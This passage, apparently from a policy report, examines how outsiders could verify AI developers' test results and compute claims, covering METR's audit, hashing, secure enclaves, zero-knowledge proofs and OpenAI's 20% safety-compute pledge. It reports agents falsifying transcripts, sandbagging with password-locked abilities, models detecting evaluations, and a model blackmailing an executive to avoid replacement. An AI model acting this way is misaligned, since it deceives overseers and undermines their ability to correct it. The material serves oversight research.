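- METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm its claims.

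The transcripts weren't fully trustworthy either. The agents had found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer's summary matches its logs and still be wrong about what happened.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR sensibly stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers of a redacted SB 53 document have no such assurance from an outsider.

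METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Evaluators who rely on a company's permission can therefore feel pressure even when the company doesn't pay them.

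The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, and could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, suggested a law forcing companies to accept investigators after a sufficiently serious incident. Such a law would remove the main weakness of METR's position, which was that OpenAI set the terms.

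### Pledges to let evaluators stay

In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators who stayed at a company could watch tests as they happened and ask why the company had dropped one, instead of reconstructing events weeks later. But both announcements were promises, and METR's visits to OpenAI came before them. To judge whether a company has kept its promise, the public would need to know who the evaluators are, what they can see and whether they can publish without permission.

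Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

A state could enforce such a promise if the developer wrote it into its safety framework, because California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If Anthropic's framework promised evaluators access to every test of a new model and the company then denied them access, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53. If the promise appeared only outside the framework, officials would probably have to show that the company had misled people, for example by claiming that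 evaluators had access when they didn't. A developer could also withdraw the promise by changing its framework.

### Sealing a report with a digital fingerprint

A developer can prove that it hasn't changed a secret report without showing the report to anyone. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces a string of 64 characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. For example, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

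Suppose a developer finishes a confidential test report on 1 March. The report states that the model completed 17 of 50 simulated cyberattacks.

1. The developer adds a long random number to the file and calculates the fingerprint of the whole.
2. It publishes the fingerprint that day and keeps the file.
3. A year later, the attorney general sues and obtains the file.
4. An expert for the court calculates its fingerprint again and compares it with the published one.

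If the two fingerprints match, the court knows that the developer wrote "17" by 1 March and hasn't since changed it to "7". The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents of a short or predictable report by calculating fingerprints for every likely version.

A dishonest developer might try to prepare two reports with the same fingerprint and show the court whichever one suited it. With SHA-256, it would need about 2^128 attempts, or 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion billion attempts per second, this would take:

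3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 11 trillion years

It would be much easier to write a false report in the first place than to alter one later without changing its fingerprint. A matching fingerprint proves only that the text is unchanged. If the model had completed 30 attacks but the original report listed 17, the fingerprint would still match.

The developer could also publish fingerprints of several reports and later produce only the most flattering one. A law could prevent this by requiring exactly one fingerprint for each filing, labelled with the model and the date. It should also require the developer to keep the file, because nobody can reconstruct a report from its fingerprint.

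Fingerprints would suit SB 53's redaction rule well, though the law doesn't require them. A developer could publish the redacted document with a fingerprint of the unredacted original. If it fingerprinted each page separately, it could later show a court a single page and prove that the page belonged to the original.

### Running a test that neither side can see

A checker needs evidence from the tests themselves to support the claim that a developer ran them properly. But the developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the evaluator doesn't want to reveal its questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this the problem of "mutual privacy" in a position paper on the external evaluation of proprietary AI. They argue that existing arrangements protect evaluators particularly poorly.

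A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, offers one solution:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and reveal only the score. Both inspect its code.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and calculates its fingerprint. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key linked to the chip's manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature to make sure that the enclave is running the agreed program.
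4. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Only the program inside the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave produces a signed statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the model and the questions.

Anyone can then verify that the agreed program produced that score. An auditor could also compare the tested model's fingerprint with that of the model on sale, in case the developer submitted a safer version for testing.

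OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials have so far involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

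Frontier models are much harder to fit into an enclave. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about 1,000 gigabytes, so the enclave would have to span at least 13 H100s and protect the connections between them. Newer chips have more memory, but the model would still have to be split.

Enclaves also depend on hardware that an attacker with physical access may be able to break. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on modern Intel and AMD server processors. With such a key, a developer could forge the signature on a test it had never run. The machine should therefore be kept where neither side can tamper with it, not in the developer's own data centre.

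### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip. It lets a developer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, which commits it to one version.
2. It runs the model on a test question and expresses every step of the calculation as equations.
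3. It generates a short proof that it knows parameters that match the fingerprint and produce the stated answer.
4. Anyone can check the proof without learning the parameters.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to prove how well a private model had performed on a set of public questions. The developer runs the model, so it can usually see the questions. An enclave keeps the evaluator's questions more secure.

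The larger obstacle is cost. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved the result of running a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, a test of 1,000 questions that took one run per question would need:

1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours ≈ 10 days

If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a single proof for a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. Developers could use more machines, and the methods may improve. But many important tests involve agents that take thousands of steps and use other software or the internet, and these runs are far harder to express as equations than a single answer.

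Neither method shows that the developer disclosed every test it ran. A developer could run ten tests and publish proof of only the two with the best results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their questions and criteria for success in advance. A law could similarly require a developer to publish a fingerprint of its full test plan before testing began, so an auditor could later look for missing results.

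### When the model behaves differently under test

Even a perfectly verified test is weak evidence if the model behaves differently in ordinary use. A model may deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (2024), by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, showed that developers could also cause this by training models to hide particular abilities unless the user entered a password. Testing such a model in an enclave would produce an authentic low score, and the tested model's fingerprint would match that of the model on sale.

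Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. On their measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Later models may be better at it.

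Whether a model thinks it is being tested could affect the results considerably. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the chance to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. These statements don't prove what caused the difference, but a developer that published only the lower figure could badly mislead readers with accurate data.

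Cryptography can't solve this problem, and an enclave that reveals only a score may hide signs of it. An auditor would do better with access to the model's written reasoning, which Brundage and colleagues include from level 1, and its internal workings, which they include from level 2. The auditor could also compare test results with records of how the model behaves for real customers, but this would require protecting the customers' privacy as well as the developer's secrets.

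## Can compute use and compute spending be verified from outside?

Outsiders cannot tell from a test score, even a verified one, how much computing went into a model. To check that, they have to separate three quantities: how much computing capacity a developer has, how much it uses, and what share goes to a stated purpose such as safety research. They can estimate capacity fairly well, because data centres are large and draw a lot of electricity, but they can estimate use only within a wide range. They can say very little about purpose, because a chip looks much the same from outside whether it is training a more powerful model or testing an old one for dangerous behaviour.

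### From chips to operations

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another, and engineers call the share of the maximum they achieve "utilisation". At 40%, the developer reaches the state laws' threshold in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

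| Utilisation | Days to reach 10^26 | Operations after 29 days | Cost of reaching 10^26 at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39 | 0.75 × 10^26 | $185 million |
| 40% | 29 | 1.0 × 10^26 | $139 million |
| 50% | 23 | 1.25 × 10^26 | $111 million |

Someone who knew the number of chips and watched them run for 29 days still couldn't tell whether the developer had crossed the threshold without also knowing the chips' utilisation. The developer would be well below the threshold at 30% utilisation and well above it at 50%.

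The $2 price comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which assumed that rate for renting an H800, a version of the H100 with similar raw speed, in its 2024 technical report on its V3 model. Prices differ between contracts and chips, so the last column is only a rough guide. DeepSeek put the training cost of V3 at about $5.6 million, but left out its earlier research and experiments. A developer can therefore report an accurate training cost that covers only a small part of the computing behind a model.

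A bill also doesn't show what the customer used the chips for. A developer could spend $139 million training one model past the threshold, running thousands of small experiments, or answering customers' questions for a month.

### Estimating capacity from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates the capacity of large data centres roughly like this:

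1. It finds a site through permits, news reports and company statements.
2. It uses satellite images to follow construction and measure the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling gives a clue to the power.
3. It compares the result with other evidence of power, such as permits for generators.
4. It converts power into chips, using the type of chip the owner is thought to have installed.

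An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts once its share of the servers and cooling is included, so a 150-megawatt site could run:

150,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW = 100,000 chips

Epoch has warned that an estimate based on cooling alone could be wrong by a factor of two, because the same fans can run at different speeds. A site estimated to hold 100,000 chips might then hold from 50,000 to 200,000. A permit or a company statement can narrow the range, but the building may be half empty, or several companies may share it.

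Financial filings help outsiders verify compute spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At the prices above, that would pay for about 64 training runs of 10^26 operations, but the total doesn't show how much, if any, went to training rather than serving customers.

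A contract can give a rough idea of capacity. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is available. That would rent about 2.1 million chips at $2 per chip-hour, or half as many at $4. Newer chips cost more and do more work, so an outsider needs to know the chip model as well as the price.

Even a company's total commitments depend on what one counts. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reported $518 billion, based on a draft seen in September. After the public filing, The New York Times counted $807 billion, including agreements that were still conditional. The Tech Portal later reported a higher total.

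Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not to the final training runs of the models it released. But Epoch had to rely on press reports and assumptions about those models, so its estimate is informed guesswork rather than verification.

### What cloud providers could report

Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider, which knows how many it supplied and for how long. Those records can sometimes rule out a breach. Suppose a provider's records show that a company rented 10 million H100-hours in total. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed no more than:

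10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A less precise number format can double an H100's speed, but the total would still be below 10^26. If the company had no other chips, it couldn't have trained a model above the threshold.

The records are less useful for proving a breach. A developer that rented 100 million hours could have performed 1.44 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, but it might have spread those operations over 50 small models. A regulator would need the developer's own job records to find out.

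Regulators and lawmakers have considered using these records. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order a year later. The rule would not have covered American developers. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a model covered by the bill, a duty that SB 53 does not include.

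A law that relies on reports from compute providers would miss companies that train on their own machines, as Google can. A developer could also split its work between several providers, so a regulator would have to add up all their reports.

### Declaring every use

A stricter scheme would require developers to declare what compute they own and how they use it, and would verify both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scheme for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. It covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not apply to small projects.

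Suppose a developer declares that it used 60% of a cluster's computing to train a model, 30% to serve customers and 10% for safety research. An inspector would need to check four things:

- The model and its outputs really came from the declared work.
- The model, data and code meet the agreed rules, such as passing a particular safety test.
- The declared uses account for everything the cluster did.
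- The developer has no hidden cluster.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to gather evidence. Security features inside the chips could record what they run. Separate devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, or measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images are only a supplement because they are less robust.

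An inspector could use the technical methods without reading the developer's code or taking a copy of its model. The devices could send their data to a small cluster that both sides had secured, which would analyse the data and report only whether it matched the declaration. Secure enclaves could do part of this work.

Power measurements would help with the third check, because the inspector could compare the electricity used with what the declared work should have needed. Utilisation again makes this difficult. If a developer claims 30% utilisation but 45% was possible, it could have finished the same work in two-thirds of the time and used the rest for something else. The inspector therefore needs a good estimate of how efficiently the work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

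One paper argues that countries could eventually verify compliance, with substantial redundancy, but that cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until research makes a lot of progress. It also warns that verification could leak secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed.

### Recomputing random samples

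An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's state and publishes a fingerprint of each save.
2. It keeps the code and data used between one save and the next. Each such stretch is a segment.
3. After training, the inspector picks segments at random.
4. A trusted computer starts from the earlier save, repeats the training and checks whether it arrives at the later one.

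The developer can't prepare only the segments it expects the inspector to choose. If 1% of all segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If the run has 10,000 segments, the inspector has to repeat only 3% of the training. For the $139 million run above, that would cost about $4 million in computing. But each saved copy of a trillion-parameter model can take up more than 10 terabytes, so storing 10,000 of them could take more than 100,000 terabytes. Using fewer, longer segments would save storage but make each check more expensive.

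Sampling is much worse at catching a small lie than a large one. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have about a 3% chance of finding it. A false figure for total compute is easier to catch, because a developer reporting half its training compute would have to hide half the run.

Repeating a calculation can also give a slightly different result without any cheating, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector has to allow for some difference without allowing enough to hide cheating. A dishonest developer might design code and data that pass the partial check even though the full run was different. Recomputation can confirm only the runs a developer declares, so the inspector still has to account for all the chips to find undeclared ones.

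### Chips that keep their own records

Another proposal is to attach a small, tamper-resistant device to every powerful AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that could make verifiable claims about what its chip had done or would do. For example, it could sign a count of the operations its chip contributed to a training run. A regulator could add up the signed counts from 100,000 chips without seeing the model. If someone tampered with the device, it would disable itself.

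The devices would be useful only if everyone trusted the factories that made them. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body to oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Inspectors would thoroughly test perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised ones, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

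The chance of detection would rise to about 95% with 3,000 compromised devices, but would be only about 10% with 100. The check would work best against someone trying to hide a huge training run, which needs many chips. Stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which the check would almost certainly miss.

Existing commercial security chips probably aren't good enough. Chip makers rush to release new products, and they design their security to stop attackers less determined than a foreign government. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could each build a guarantee processor and place both beside the same chip, so neither country would have to trust the other's. In their example, this raises the expense from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Powerful chips already in use have no such processor, so their owners would still have to register them.

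### How much computing can stay hidden?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers the harder task of checking whether countries have obeyed a ban on certain AI research. It lists 28 methods, from whistleblowers to automatic reviews of a developer's code. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

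Research can be hard to detect because it may need few chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have come up with around half of the technical innovations in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing capacity than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A developer could therefore hide some research on such a cluster, but not the training of a frontier model, because eight H100s at 40% utilisation would take almost 1,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

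One of Scher's simplest methods, which would suit a state disclosure law, is to have five or more employees from different parts of a company sign a statement that it obeyed the rules. American law already makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. A state could similarly make a developer's senior engineers certify its training compute. This wouldn't stop determined liars, but they would find it harder to blame a miscalculation.

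| Method | Readiness | Cost | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | In use | Low | Empty or shared buildings; hidden sites |
| Cloud-provider reports | Billing records exist | Low | Privately owned chips; orders split between providers |
| Staff statements and whistleblowers | Ready | Low | Staff lie, stay silent or don't know |
| Recomputing samples | Needs research | A few percent of training compute, plus storage and trusted machines | Forged records; undeclared runs |
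| Power sensors and network taps | Need research | Equipment at every site | Tampering; work disguised as inefficiency |
| Guarantee processors | Need new designs and trusted factories | Perhaps 5–10% of the chip's cost | Compromised devices; older chips |

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A promise about what compute will be used for is harder to check than a promise about how much will be used. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on that problem.

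Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to 20%. The team got its computing from OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team had received around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

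One of Kahn's sources said that the company had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI's computing in July 2023 amounted to 100 units a year, and the amount it used then doubled annually, to 200, 400 and 800. The pledge could mean very different things:

| Reading of the pledge | Safety computing over four years | Share of the 1,500 units used |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the July 2023 amount each year | 20 units | 1.3% |
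| 20% of the July 2023 amount each year | 80 units | 5.3% |
| 20% of all computing each year | 300 units | 20% |

OpenAI could also have meant to provide most of the computing in the fourth year. If so, nobody could prove before July 2027 that it had broken the promise.

In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI how it would keep the pledge or, if it wouldn't, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would keep the pledge over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). On 1 August, Sam Altman described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV (2024).

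The original announcement partly supports Altman, since OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. But the pledge was about controlling superintelligent AI, and OpenAI had described its safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. Counting all safety work would therefore make the pledge much easier to meet.

The refused requests became public only because insiders talked about them. Satellite images or electricity bills would not have helped, since OpenAI could have used the same chips for either purpose. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

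### What counts as safety work?

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a job takes 100 units of computing and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of the 120 units, or about 17%. A company that monitored all its work this way could report using about a sixth of its computing for safety without doing any research on how to control future models.

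Other work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer and more useful to paying customers. Tests for dangerous capabilities protect the public, but a developer may also have to run them before it can release a product. A strict definition of safety work might exclude both kinds of work, while a loose one could include a large part of ordinary development.

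Safety's share of computing also depends on the total used. In the week when safety work took 6% of Anthropic's research computing, it took 12% of the part that AI systems directed, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If research used half of all Anthropic's computing, the 6% would be only 3% of the company's total. A single week may also be unusual, for instance if the company was testing a model for release.

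The unit used to measure compute also matters. Suppose a company gives its safety team the oldest fifth of its chips, which run at a third of the speed of the rest. The team has 20% of the chips but can perform only about 8% of the company's total operations.

An auditor with access to a developer's job records could use sampling to check the share of compute the developer reports using for safety work. If 80 of 400 randomly chosen chip-hours went to safety work, the true share would probably be between 16% and 24%. But two auditors might classify the same job differently. Software that monitors only a chip's activity would do worse, because it might distinguish training a model from running one but couldn't show why the developer was doing either.

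### Proposals on safety spending

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. A group of Western and Chinese scientists had asked leading developers for a similar commitment in October 2023.

Requiring companies to spend a fixed minimum share of their computing on safety work would give safety teams a stronger claim to chips that a product launch also needs. It would also encourage companies to relabel existing work as safety work, or to run expensive experiments of little value. Requiring companies only to disclose the share would create less pressure to waste computing. However, the figures would be comparable only if the law defined safety work, the total it is measured against and the unit of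 measurement, and let an auditor see the records of computing jobs.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) suggests a more flexible approach. If the danger from automated AI research crossed a set threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made automation safer. Officials would then need a way to tell whether the resources had moved. The paper also recommends developing verification technology faster, but it advises against legally requiring companies to publish details of how far they have automated their research.

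Proposed laws already use research spending to decide which companies to regulate. Under the framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill, a company that trained very large models would be covered if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To apply that rule, regulators would have to define and check AI research spending. They would then know a company's total research spending, but not the share that went to safety.

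By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had not set a minimum for safety spending or required developers to disclose what they spend. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the main proposals in Congress concerned matters such as audits, incident reports and testing before release, and none had become law by late November. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to a rule on computing power for safety. Developers that sign it agree to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate resources, including computing power, but the Code doesn't specify an amount.
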